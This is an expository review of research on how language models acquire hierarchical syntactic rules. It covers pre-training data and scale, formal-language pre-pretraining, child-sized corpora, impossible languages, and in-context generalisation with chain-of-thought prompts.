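*How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) investigated which features of pre-training matter most for syntactic generalisation. It first compared versions of T5 that differed in size and shape but were all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Larger models tended to generalise more hierarchically, but the effect depended heavily on where the extra weights were added. On a common scale, the slope relating size to whole-sentence accuracy was 0.70 for added layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward layers (the processing between rounds of attention), and 0.13 for longer word vectors.

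They then pre-trained their own models on different kinds of text and fine-tuned each one five times. A model with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers, pre-trained on five million words of speech to children, moved the main auxiliary in 73% of test questions. The same design pre-trained on ten million words of Wikipedia did so in 46%. Doubling the number of layers made little difference to either score.

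Larger corpora narrowed the gap slowly. Models needed about 100 million words to get more than half of the questions right when trained on general web text or on Simple Wikipedia, which uses a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. They needed a billion words when trained on ordinary Wikipedia. Adding the child-directed speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text did not help.

Mueller and Linzen suggest that a small vocabulary lets a model see each word in more contexts, and that short sentences make sentence structure clearer. They did not test these explanations separately. Another possible explanation is that child-directed speech contains more questions. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, report that questions make up 40% of their English child-directed data, and that the advantage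 of this data on one benchmark came partly from items involving questions. Mueller and Linzen found that the corpora ranked in the same order on passives, which more questions would not obviously explain. However, scores on passives were much higher overall, which left less room for differences.

Padovani and colleagues found the opposite ordering on subject-verb agreement. Their next-word models chose the correct sentence of a pair 60% of the time after training on English child-directed speech and 71% after training on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Training on Wikipedia also gave better results in French and German. This makes it unlikely that simple language is better for learning syntax in general, though it doesn't directly contradict Mueller and Linzen's result, because these models weren't fine-tuned on ambiguous examples.

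### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt and colleagues measured separately whether a model represents a feature and whether it prefers to use that feature. They pre-trained three copies of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, at each of four data sizes, from one million to one billion words of Wikipedia and book text. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

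To test which features each model represented, they fine-tuned it on unambiguous examples of a single feature, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". If the model then classified new kinds of sentences correctly, it must have had access to that feature. Most models passed nearly all of these control tests, but those pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four linguistic features.

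The preference tests paired each linguistic feature with each of the five surface features, making 20 ambiguous tasks. In one task, every training sentence with an "-ing" main verb also contained the word "the", and no other sentence did. The models pre-trained on a billion words or less mostly followed the surface feature, even when they had passed the controls for both features. Only RoBERTa-base often followed the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface one much of the time. So the models needed far more pre-training text to prefer linguistic features than to learn them.

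Most models did not use sentence length to classify, even when it predicted the class perfectly, but they showed a strong preference for capitalisation. Whether a model prefers syntax therefore depends on which surface feature competes with it.

Later small models behaved similarly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on limited text, used the same ambiguous tasks. Most entries scored below zero, meaning they favoured surface features. ELC-BERT, a modified transformer, was an exception, with high positive scores on average, so a change of design can sometimes make up for a shortage of text.

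### How many disambiguating examples change the rule

Warstadt and colleagues included 10, 30 or 100 disambiguating examples in the 10,000 used for fine-tuning (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%). For each amount of pre-training, there was a fairly sharp point at which models began to generalise by the linguistic feature across the 20 tasks.

| Words of pre-training text | Disambiguating examples needed, out of 10,000 |
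|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 were not enough for a full switch |
| 10 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Few or none, depending on the task |

Some individual tasks were harder. When the choice was between an irregular past-tense verb and capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating examples, while the models pre-trained on 100 million and one billion words needed 100. The models pre-trained on one million words gave up the capitalisation rule after enough contrary examples, but never adopted the linguistic one.

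A model that follows the surface rule on almost every test sentence can still abandon it when just 1% of its training data contradicts it. More pre-training reduced the evidence needed for this switch, even where it didn't change the rule a model inferred from purely ambiguous data.

The experiment's design limits how far the numbers apply to other settings, including prompts. Fine-tuning made five passes through the data, so each disambiguating example could adjust the weights five times, whereas an exemplar in a prompt doesn't adjust them at all. The training set always had 10,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the count of disambiguating examples matters or their proportion. If the proportion matters, a single disambiguating exemplar in a short prompt would far exceed the one in a thousand that was enough for RoBERTa-base. If the count matters, a short prompt may not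 have room for enough of them. Most of the competing features were also not the linear rules for questions or agreement, for which the thresholds could be different.

### Does the preference carry over to another language?

If pre-training taught a general preference for hierarchical rules, evidence for such rules in one language should help with another. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose filtered Wikipedia experiment showed a gain of 5.5 percentage points within English, repeated the comparison across languages. They trained networks first on German, Russian or Japanese text, with or without sentences that favour the hierarchical rule, and then on English text without such sentences.

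On the artificial agreement test, the hierarchical evidence raised English accuracy by 1.7 points when the first language was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. On the smaller test of natural sentences, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points when the first language was German. These weak effects fit the finding that even the within-English gain depended on shared vocabulary. They don't conflict with mT5's success at moving German noun phrases after English fine-tuning, because these networks were small and trained on little text, while mT5 was trained on large amounts of both languages.

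### Pre-training on formal languages

Artificial bracket languages share no vocabulary with English, so they are a purer test of whether structure alone can transfer. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* uses a short phase of such training, called pre-pretraining. In one language, k-Dyck, brackets of k types must close in nested order, as in "([{}])". In k-Shuffle Dyck, every bracket must still close, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "([{])}".

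The shuffled version worked best. With it, a model with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the final loss that ordinary training reached with 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* also reports that the half of the attention heads most useful for brackets remained important after the English training. The model did better on English when the researchers kept only those heads than when they kept a random half.

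They attribute the benefit to hierarchical structure, but all four formal languages they tried improved scores on the BLiMP sentence pairs. These included the repeated strings, which have no hierarchy and made the models worse at predicting English. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) used a newer artificial language modelled more closely on linguistic theory, and its best version reached a BLiMP score of 76.4%, the same as k-Shuffle Dyck's.

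Larger experiments in 2026 weakened the syntactic explanation further. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to seven billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. (The first author is not the Yamaguchi of the cross-language study.) Bracket training usually improved results on general benchmarks, but across 12 combinations of model size and training text, only one gain on BLiMP was larger than the score's fluctuation during training. In all 12, the models improved at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Pre-pretraining on the successive states of a grid of cells, which has no nested structure, helped about as much as brackets did. The common element seems to be practice at finding a particular earlier item.

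Pre-training on ordinary text can also speed up later learning for reasons that have little to do with syntax. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one corpus, discarded everything tied to its vocabulary, and continued training on English. After ten million words of the new text, earlier training on English had reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by up to 45%, compared with 11% for earlier training on brackets. Most of the advantage came from an induction circuit, a few attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. A random network with a hand-built copy of this circuit did just as well after 30 million words. Because the circuit matches identical words and ignores phrases, faster learning after pre-training is not by itself evidence of a syntactic bias.

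Even the general benefit of bracket training is disputed. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the experiment in six European languages. It reproduced the original gain, but the gain did not hold consistently across languages, model sizes and ways of dividing text into tokens, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026). In Stern and colleagues' own experiments, better-chosen starting weights shrank the advantage, and it had disappeared by a billion tokens of English. Training on English alone with the same amount of computation always predicted English at least as well. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues saw benefits last much longer, but they measured benchmark scores instead of prediction error and did not vary the starting weights.

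Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the artificial data once English training began. This could be a problem for Mueller and Linzen's idea of training a model on child-directed speech until it prefers hierarchical rules, and then on a larger corpus. But child-directed speech is much closer to other English than brackets are, so models might retain more of what they learn from it.

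## Can networks learn the syntactic rule from as much language as a child hears?

Networks trained on a child-sized amount of English learn a good deal of grammar but mostly fail to learn the syntactic rule for yes/no questions. Yedetore and colleagues cite an estimate that American children hear 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, roughly a thousandth of the amount RoBERTa-base was trained on. Experiments within this limit bear on the strong version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which assumes that general-purpose abilities would not be enough.

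### Training on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues used the North American part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, and removed what the children said. They trained ten LSTMs and ten four-layer transformers to predict each next word in about 8.5 million words of this text. Both kinds of network predicted new text better than a model that counts five-word sequences. On each contrast in a broader grammar test, most of the networks chose the right sentence over 90% of the time.

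The networks did much worse on questions. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", they chose the correct question second least often of the six versions described earlier. They most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which fronts the first auxiliary but deletes the main one. Two of the six versions front the main auxiliary without deleting the first. The transformers chose one of these two 27% of the time and the LSTMs 26%, while random choice would have given 33%.

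In a second experiment, the networks were trained on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from CHILDES to turn statements into questions. They almost always began new questions like those in training with the right word. When MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-MAIN gave different questions, the networks followed MOVE-FIRST more often. Training on the whole corpus beforehand made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

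The models in Yedetore's experiments failed, but Mueller and Linzen's model usually moved the main auxiliary after pre-training on even less speech to children. Mueller and Linzen used a deeper model and fine-tuned it on different examples. Either difference could have contributed to its success, so Yedetore's result does not show that speech to children lacks the information needed to learn the syntactic rule.

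### Adding meaning

Children hear sentences in situations that give clues to their meaning, whereas these networks had only the words. To test whether meaning would help, Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, added a task to McCoy's artificial question data. Besides copying statements and forming questions, the network had to translate statements into logical formulas. For example, "The newt does sleep" became Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)), where ιx.Newt(x) stands for "the newt". The questions in the training data still fitted both rules.

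With early stopping and a separate encoder, as in Petty and Frank's experiments, transformers chose the main auxiliary in 5% of test questions when trained without the formulas and in 60% when trained with them. Over 300,000 training steps, language models trained without the formulas showed the familiar late and unreliable shift to the hierarchical rule. Adding the formulas made the shift much faster and more consistent. It also helped the encoder-decoder networks, which mostly stayed above 75% after the first 10,000 steps.

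Yedetore and Kim then varied the extra task to see why it worked. Copying formulas without translating sentences did not help, so the formulas' nested structure alone was not enough. Translating sentences into bracketed phrases did not reliably help either. But when the task was to mark the main auxiliary, language models learned the hierarchical question rule quickly, though encoder-decoder networks did not. Yedetore and Kim suggest that translating sentences into formulas helps because it requires the network to identify the main auxiliary.

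Agreement may have the same effect in ordinary training, since the main auxiliary is the one that agrees with the subject. When all plural nouns and plural auxiliaries were removed from the data, eight of ten language models followed the linear rule completely, and the other two followed the hierarchical rule only 43% and 67% of the time. Agreement therefore seems to drive much of the structural grokking on questions. However, models that also learned to translate sentences into formulas still learned the hierarchical rule without agreement.

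Children do not receive logical formulas, and Yedetore and Kim present theirs as an upper limit on what a child could work out from context. The sentences in their experiment also came from a small artificial grammar. The experiment identifies a source of information that text-only studies leave out, but it does not measure how much of that information reaches a child.

### Four kinds of grammatical knowledge

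Question formation might be unusually hard, so Yang and colleagues built POSH-Bench, which tests models on four phenomena for which linguists have made the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Each item is a pair of sentences, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability.

| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
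| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot move out of) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (whom "himself" or "herself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

They trained transformers, LSTMs and models that count five-word sequences on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. The three smaller sizes span estimates of what children hear by the age of five, and the largest corresponds to what they hear by early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the smaller corpora was transcribed speech, including CHILDES, film subtitles and conversations between adults. The rest was simple writing such as children's stories.

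For the three smaller sizes, they made one version with the direct positive evidence removed and another with it put back at its natural rate. Only question formation and binding have direct evidence that a program can find. For question formation, the program removed every question whose subject had a relative clause, about 0.22% of sentences. It tended to remove too much rather than too little, and a check of 1,000 likely sentences found no disambiguating questions left.

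These are the percentages correct on question formation, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model and training text | 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, direct evidence removed | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | – |
| Transformer, direct evidence included | 55.0 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Transformer, Wikipedia | 61.0 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| Five-word counts, direct evidence removed | 60.7 | 56.8 | 56.9 | – |
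| Five-word counts, direct evidence included | 51.5 | 52.7 | 50.1 | 57.5 |

With the direct evidence removed, transformers beat chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The scores for questions are poor support for this conclusion. A model that only counts five-word sequences, and so cannot represent a main clause, did better on the same text at all three sizes. The transformers' small advantage over guessing could also come from familiar word sequences, as it did for the bigram model in the older debate.

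More text did not help with questions either. At 100 million words, the transformers' score was no longer distinguishable from chance. Yang and colleagues write that the child-style text worked better than Wikipedia for question formation, but their scores are higher for Wikipedia at every size. The public version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with the same design as their larger transformers, reached 78.7% after training on 40 gigabytes of text.

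Scores on the other phenomena did improve with scale. The binding score rose from 52.8% at 10 million words to 65.1% at 50 million without direct evidence, and reached 73.1% on the full 100-million-word corpus. Under the same three conditions, the island score rose from 68.2% to 72.2% and then to 81.5%. The "wanna" score was already 77.7% at 10 million words, but the five-word model scored 77.4%. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is five words long, so counting word sequences may be enough to reject it.

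Children seem to learn faster. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the transformers were still at 73% after 100 million words. On questions, children's scores aren't directly comparable with the models', because a child who has to produce a whole question can't get half of them right by guessing. Comparing their progress is more informative. The older half of Crain and Nakayama's children made far fewer errors than the younger half, while the transformers did not improve with ten times the text.

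Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. For question formation, removing it appeared to help slightly, perhaps because the removed sentences were complicated and the remaining text was easier to learn from. The two transformer rows differ little compared with the variation between copies, so they are weak evidence that disambiguating questions don't help a learner.

### Building in a preference

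Yang and colleagues also tried three changes that might make a small transformer learn more like a child, using 10 million words and three copies of each network:

- They trained the network on crossing brackets before English, as in the pre-pretraining experiments.
- They used a Tree-Planted Transformer, which learns to direct its attention according to the distances between words in a syntax tree.
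- They made the network favour nearby words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory.

The last method subtracts a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word. For a word d places back, the penalty in pass t through the data is d × 0.6ᵗ. The penalty for a word ten places back is 6 in pass 1 but only 0.06 in pass 10, so by then the network can attend to distant words almost freely.

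The Tree-Planted Transformer scored highest on three broad tests of grammar, followed by the networks with the memory limit. On POSH-Bench the gains were smaller, and none of the changes helped consistently across all phenomena. Tree-planting helped with question formation and binding, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

The gain on questions fits McCoy's finding that correct trees favour the hierarchical rule. But an automatic parser supplied the trees, so the network received information about English syntax that no child hears. A child would have to infer those trees or be born with something that makes them easy to find.

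### Languages that no human could learn

Another test is whether networks find unnatural languages harder to learn than natural ones. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that large language models cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. If they are right, the models lack the constraints that, on the nativist view, keep children from considering rules like MOVE-FIRST.

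Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others used a counting rule, which linguists widely agree no human language has. In these, a marker showed whether the verb was singular or plural:

- In the English-like control, the marker followed the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".
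- In the counting language, it came four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

The models learned unaltered English more efficiently than any shuffled version. For the counting languages, overall prediction was only slightly worse than for the control, so Kallini and colleagues measured the surprisal of the marker itself, −log₂ p(marker | preceding words), which is low when the model gives the marker a high probability. Surprisal was lowest in the control throughout training. The models did learn to count, but less well than they learned to put the marker next to the verb.

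Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that we can't learn anything about syntax from this comparison. The control language places the marker beside the verb and the counting language places it at a distance, so distant markers may simply be harder for the models to learn. Both languages also contain the same hierarchical rules for questions and agreement. Linguists find it striking that human languages relate distant words by phrase structure and never by counting. A test of that asymmetry would need two languages that both place the marker at a distance, one by phrase structure and the other by counting.

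Hunter suggests comparing two languages. One puts the marker at the end of the verb's object ("He clean the bookshelf S with glee"), and the other puts it four words after the verb ("He clean the bookshelf with glee S"). A model with a human-like preference should find the first language easier, but Hunter takes no position on which one a model would find easier. Building a corpus for the first language requires finding the end of every object, which is hard to automate and sometimes controversial.

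Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, support an explanation that doesn't involve phrases. They measured how uncertain the next symbol is when one knows only the m − 1 symbols before it:

H_m = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

Here c is a sequence of m − 1 symbols and y is the symbol that follows. Rearranging the words of every sentence by a fixed, reversible scheme leaves the uncertainty about whole sentences unchanged but can raise this local uncertainty. Transformers and LSTMs both did worse on languages with higher local uncertainty, including randomly generated ones unrelated to English. A marker next to its verb is easy to predict from the previous word, so the result for counting could arise even if the networks are not sensitive to syntax.

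Later attempts to extend the original finding had mixed results. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each. The natural version was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Local shuffling made eight of the nine languages harder, but complete reversal made only two harder. Reversal keeps the same words next to each other, so on Someya's account it should make little difference. It also keeps phrases intact, in mirror image, so its small effect is not evidence that the models learn rules based on word position. Ziv and colleagues included a counting rule, but they compared it with a marker next to the verb, as Kallini and colleagues had.

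Their tokenisation and training schedule differed from the original's, and they accept that this could have changed the results. In Wang and Ma (2026), *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, reversed English was again harder for GPT-2 to learn. A rule that placed negation according to whether the number of words was odd or even made almost no difference on the larger corpus, and LSTMs performed almost the same on all the languages. Wang and Ma trained each network only once per language, so these differences are weak evidence.

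*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models' successes at learning impossible languages matter more than their failures. Models learned several of these languages almost as easily as English, and the ones that were harder to learn were more complex or random. This counts against treating the models as copies of human learners, but they can still be used to test what a child's input contains. A learner that could master both English and a counting language would still have found the rules of English in the data.

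### What a success or a failure can prove

If even one network with no built-in syntax learned the syntactic rule from the language a child hears, that would refute the claim that learning the rule from such input requires built-in syntax. It would not show that children learn the rule the same way, since they might still rely on innate syntax.

Failures support weaker conclusions than successes, because the fault may lie in the network, its objective or the missing context. Yedetore and colleagues' results refute the idea that any learner good at predicting child-directed speech will generalise as children do, but leave open whether some other general learner would succeed. The researchers lean towards thinking that none would, on the grounds that LSTMs and transformers are the best general learners of language available. Mueller and Linzen's more successful transformer makes that inference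 doubtful.

Nativists have replied to the successes by looking for knowledge that even large models lack. According to Yang and colleagues, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir found in 2024 that pre-trained models miss exceptions to island constraints. For example, "Which papers did you leave without reading?" is bad, but "Which papers did you file without reading?" is fine, because the papers are also what you filed. A shortage of data can't explain such errors in models trained on far more text than a child hears. The failure is therefore more telling than a failure by models trained on 10 million words, though it still applies only to the particular networks tested.

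Ziv and colleagues summarise a more basic objection from Danny Fox and Katzir, that language models do not separate what is grammatical from what is likely. A model can give a grammatical sentence about an odd event a lower probability than an ungrammatical one about an ordinary event. Comparing closely matched sentences reduces this problem, but the five-word model's scores show that a model can still give the right sentence a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the rule.

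On the empiricist side, Steven Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that models acquire syntax without innate grammatical principles, and that this undermines the case for such principles in humans. The claim that models acquire syntax this way is well supported for large models. But whether the argument extends to children also depends on how much text the models needed, and the results on question formation from models trained on about as much language as a child hears so far count against it.

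Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the Kallini study, make a more limited claim. According to Kallini and Potts (2025) in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, they take the experiments as evidence that models share some human biases, such as a preference for keeping related words close together. Kallini and Potts propose testing this by changing the models, for instance by limiting their nearly perfect memory for earlier words, and checking whether the changed models separate possible from impossible languages more sharply. They treat Hunter's comparison as an open question for the same research programme.

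A shared preference for nearby words would be a general bias, not an innate rule of grammar, so it would support only the weak conclusion of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It also would not explain why children choose the hierarchical rule, because a learner guided only by closeness would choose AGREE-RECENT.

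## Which rule do language models infer from ambiguous examples in a prompt?

Given a few ambiguous examples in a prompt, language models from 2023 and earlier mostly followed the syntactic rule, but some made many errors. The evidence comes almost entirely from *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, in which Mueller and colleagues tested ten models on question formation and tense reinflection. None of their prompts contained disambiguating examples, so the study does not show whether a model would give up the rule it inferred.

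### The prompts

Each prompt normally contained eight exemplars that fit both rules, followed by one new sentence to transform. In the plain format, the exemplars contained only inputs and answers. The other two formats used chain-of-thought prompting, in which each exemplar also includes intermediate steps and the model must write similar steps before answering. Verbal steps describe in words which part of the sentence is the main subject, which is the main verb phrase, and so on. Code steps store those parts in Python variables and combine them into the answer.

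Here is a simplified question-formation prompt in the code format, put together from sentences and variable names in the study:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Exemplar: input | The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn. |
| Exemplar: steps | main_subject = "The yaks", main_auxiliary = "have", main_object = "your unicorn" |
| Exemplar: answer | Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn? |
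| More exemplars | Seven more in the same format |
| Test input | My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks. |

The model then has to write the steps for the test sentence, followed by the question, which begins with "Haven't" under MOVE-MAIN and "Have" under MOVE-FIRST.

In the tense exemplars, the nouns in each sentence are either all singular or all plural, as in "Her newt around your unicorn confused some quail". The code steps list which verbs belong to which noun. For "Your peacocks that admired the raven remembered your vulture", they assign both verbs to "peacocks" and none to "raven" or "vulture".

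Adding steps makes the exemplars less ambiguous. The yak example still fits MOVE-FIRST, but labelling "have" as the main auxiliary strongly hints at the syntactic rule, if the model has learned the term. Only the plain prompts test which rule a model infers without such a hint.

For each task, Mueller and colleagues used 100 in-distribution sentences and 100 generalisation sentences. They considered this enough because the sentences come from a small artificial grammar and differ mainly in their words. But a model with a true accuracy of 90% could easily score between 84% and 96% on 100 sentences, so small differences between models mean little. They also released only one prompt for each task and format, which suggests that they did not measure how much the choice of exemplars affects the scores.

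### How the models compared

The study plots generalisation accuracy but gives exact figures for only two models. The table combines those figures with the comparisons Mueller and colleagues describe in words. Many training details are estimates because OpenAI published little about its models.

| Model | Weights | Code in pre-training | Later training | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 175 billion | Probably little | Human demonstrations and highly rated outputs | Poor; did not learn the tasks well |
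| code-davinci-002 | Unknown | 20% | None | Best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models; 97% on questions with code steps |
| text-davinci-002 | Unknown | Unknown, but based on code-davinci-002 | Human demonstrations and highly rated outputs | Better than text-davinci-003 |
| text-davinci-003 | Unknown | Unknown, but similar to text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Worse than text-davinci-002 and CodeLlama |
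| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | Unknown | Builds on text-davinci-003, adapted for chat | Poor; did not learn the tasks well |
| GPT-4 | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated | Level with code-davinci-002; 97% on questions with code steps |
| PaLM and Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 5% | None for PaLM, human demonstrations for Flan-PaLM | Good, but rank unclear |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 4% | None | Worse than CodeLlama on questions, similar on tense |
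| CodeLlama | 34 billion | 20% | Human and model-written demonstrations | Better than Llama 2 on questions |

Larger models did not consistently generalise better. CodeLlama did better on questions than Llama 2, which is twice its size, and both did better than GPT-3, which is larger still. However, GPT-3 had trouble even with in-distribution sentences, so its low generalisation score may reflect difficulty with the task rather than use of another rule.

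The two PaLM models are the largest whose size is known, and they learned the tasks, but the study ranks them inconsistently. One passage puts them below both Llama models, while another includes them among the best generalisers and leaves out Llama 2. The order may depend on the task and the prompt format.

Llama 2 was also pre-trained on more text (about two trillion tokens) than PaLM (780 billion) or GPT-3 (400 billion). Size might still help among models trained on the same text, but comparing these models cannot show whether it does.

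### Does training on code help?

On average, models trained on a lot of code scored higher with all three prompt formats. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code trains a model to track values over long distances and handle nested structures, such as functions within classes, and that this helps with sentences too.

The most direct comparison is between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code. CodeLlama did better on questions but about the same on tense reinflection. However, the models differed in more than code training. The CodeLlama model was half the size and had extra training in following instructions, and Mueller and colleagues chose it because it did best in preliminary experiments. They also compressed Llama 2 to fit it on one graphics processor.

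The study's grouping of models is also debatable. It treats PaLM, with code making up an estimated 5% of its training data, as a code-trained model, but not Llama 2, with an estimated 4%. By those estimates, Llama 2 was trained on about 80 billion tokens of code and PaLM on only 39 billion.

Two members of the same team later helped run a controlled experiment, which gave a different result. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pre-trained small models of identical design, each with 374 million weights, on different mixtures of web text and code. In one series, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens in total, with code replacing up to 90% of the text. In the other, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. For comparison, they trained some models on extra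 text instead of the code.

They then fine-tuned the models to turn active sentences into passive ones, using the English task from *Coloring the Blank Slate*. In both series, the more code a model had been trained on, the less accurate it was on the generalisation test. Models trained on extra text did better than those trained on extra code.

Training on code did help models translate sentences into logical formulas. The trend lines predict improvements of about 15 and 16 percentage points in the two series as the share of code goes from 0% to 100%, for sentences with unfamiliar structures and the simpler of two formula notations. Perhaps code mainly helps models produce output that resembles code. This might explain some of the code-trained models' success with code steps, but not their advantage with plain prompts.

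Petty and colleagues describe their result as partly in conflict with the prompting study. The result does not refute that study, because their models learned by fine-tuning and were too small for advanced in-context learning. They also counted a passive sentence as correct only if every word was right, so training on code might have lowered the score by causing errors unrelated to the choice of rule. But the experiment shows that training on code does not improve syntactic generalisation in every setting. The prompting study has no equally controlled evidence that such training improves syntactic generalisation from examples in a prompt.

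### Does human feedback do harm?

text-davinci-003 did at least as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on in-distribution sentences, but it generalised worse than text-davinci-002. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations written by people and the model outputs that people rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce more of what people rate highly. Mueller and colleagues speculate that this method favours text whose meaning people approve of and makes the model less sensitive to syntax.

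Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary. It rests on a single model, and the two models' training may have differed in other ways that OpenAI did not disclose. GPT-4 also seems to be a counterexample, because it generalised as well as any model in the study and was apparently trained with human feedback too. Mueller and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 as evidence that human feedback makes a model's confidence less reliable, which implies that GPT-4 had this training.

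### What written steps change

Chain-of-thought prompting did not usually make the models generalise better, even though the steps pointed out the syntactic structure in every exemplar. These were the typical effects compared with plain prompts:

| Task | Steps | In-distribution accuracy | Generalisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Verbal | Higher | No improvement |
| Question formation | Code | Higher for models trained on code | No improvement |
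| Tense reinflection | Verbal | Lower | Lower by a similar amount |
| Tense reinflection | Code | About the same | Lower |

Mueller and colleagues found that code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 made the best use of written steps, while GPT-3 consistently did worse with them. Someone who tested question formation only on in-distribution sentences could easily conclude that the steps had taught the models the syntactic rule.

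The code format let Mueller and colleagues check each model's steps. They measured reasoning accuracy, or how often a model stored the right words in each variable, and faithfulness, or how often its answer matched its own variables. If a model stores "The salamanders" as the main subject but begins its question with "Have the yaks", its answer is unfaithful, whether or not the stored subject was correct.

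Models that wrote more accurate reasoning steps also tended to follow them more closely. The researchers had expected weaker models either to write correct steps and ignore them, or to write wrong steps and follow them. The rank correlation between reasoning accuracy and faithfulness was 0.87, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. Each measure had a correlation of 0.71 with generalisation accuracy.

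These correlations do not establish that correct steps cause correct answers. A model with a better grasp of grammar would probably write better steps and better answers even if the steps did not affect the answers. The faithfulness score has the same limitation, because it measures only whether the steps and the answer match.

### Renaming the variables

Mueller and colleagues also changed the code steps to see which parts mattered. In one version of the question-formation prompt, they replaced names such as "main_subject" and "main_auxiliary" with made-up words such as "wug" and "dax". In another, they swapped the meaningful names, so that "main_object" might hold the verb phrase "has entertained". Each name kept the same role in all the exemplars.

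| Variable names | code-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 97–98% | 97% |
| Made-up | 76% | 96% |
| Swapped | 83% | 97% |

When the grammatical labels are replaced with made-up names, an exemplar might show that "have" is the "wug", but not whether a "wug" is the main auxiliary or the first one. GPT-4 still fronted the main auxiliary nearly every time, so it did not need the labels to infer the syntactic rule. However, code-davinci-002's accuracy dropped by 21 percentage points without them.

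Mueller and colleagues suggest that code-davinci-002 may rely on the meaning of terms like "subject" and "verb". If so, misleading labels should do more harm than meaningless ones, but the model scored slightly higher when the names were swapped than when they were meaningless. The seven-point difference could be chance in a test of 100 sentences. It is also possible that any unusual name makes the format harder for the model to follow.

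### Which errors the models made

On tense reinflection, all the models made the verb agree with its subject, the syntactic answer, more often than not. Most of their errors followed AGREE-RECENT, where the verb agrees with the nearest noun instead, as in "The yak upon my ravens entertain her zebras".

On question formation, most of each model's errors came from MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE, which fronts whichever auxiliary is not negated. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo relied heavily on this rule. Because MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE doesn't depend on word position, a low score on questions is not evidence that a prompted model follows MOVE-FIRST, the rule that the first transformers trained from scratch followed.

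A single error often fits both MOVE-FIRST and MOVE-AFFIRMATIVE. For example, either rule turns "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks" into a question beginning with "Have". Mueller and colleagues describe their error analysis as qualitative and do not report counts, so MOVE-FIRST may account for some errors.

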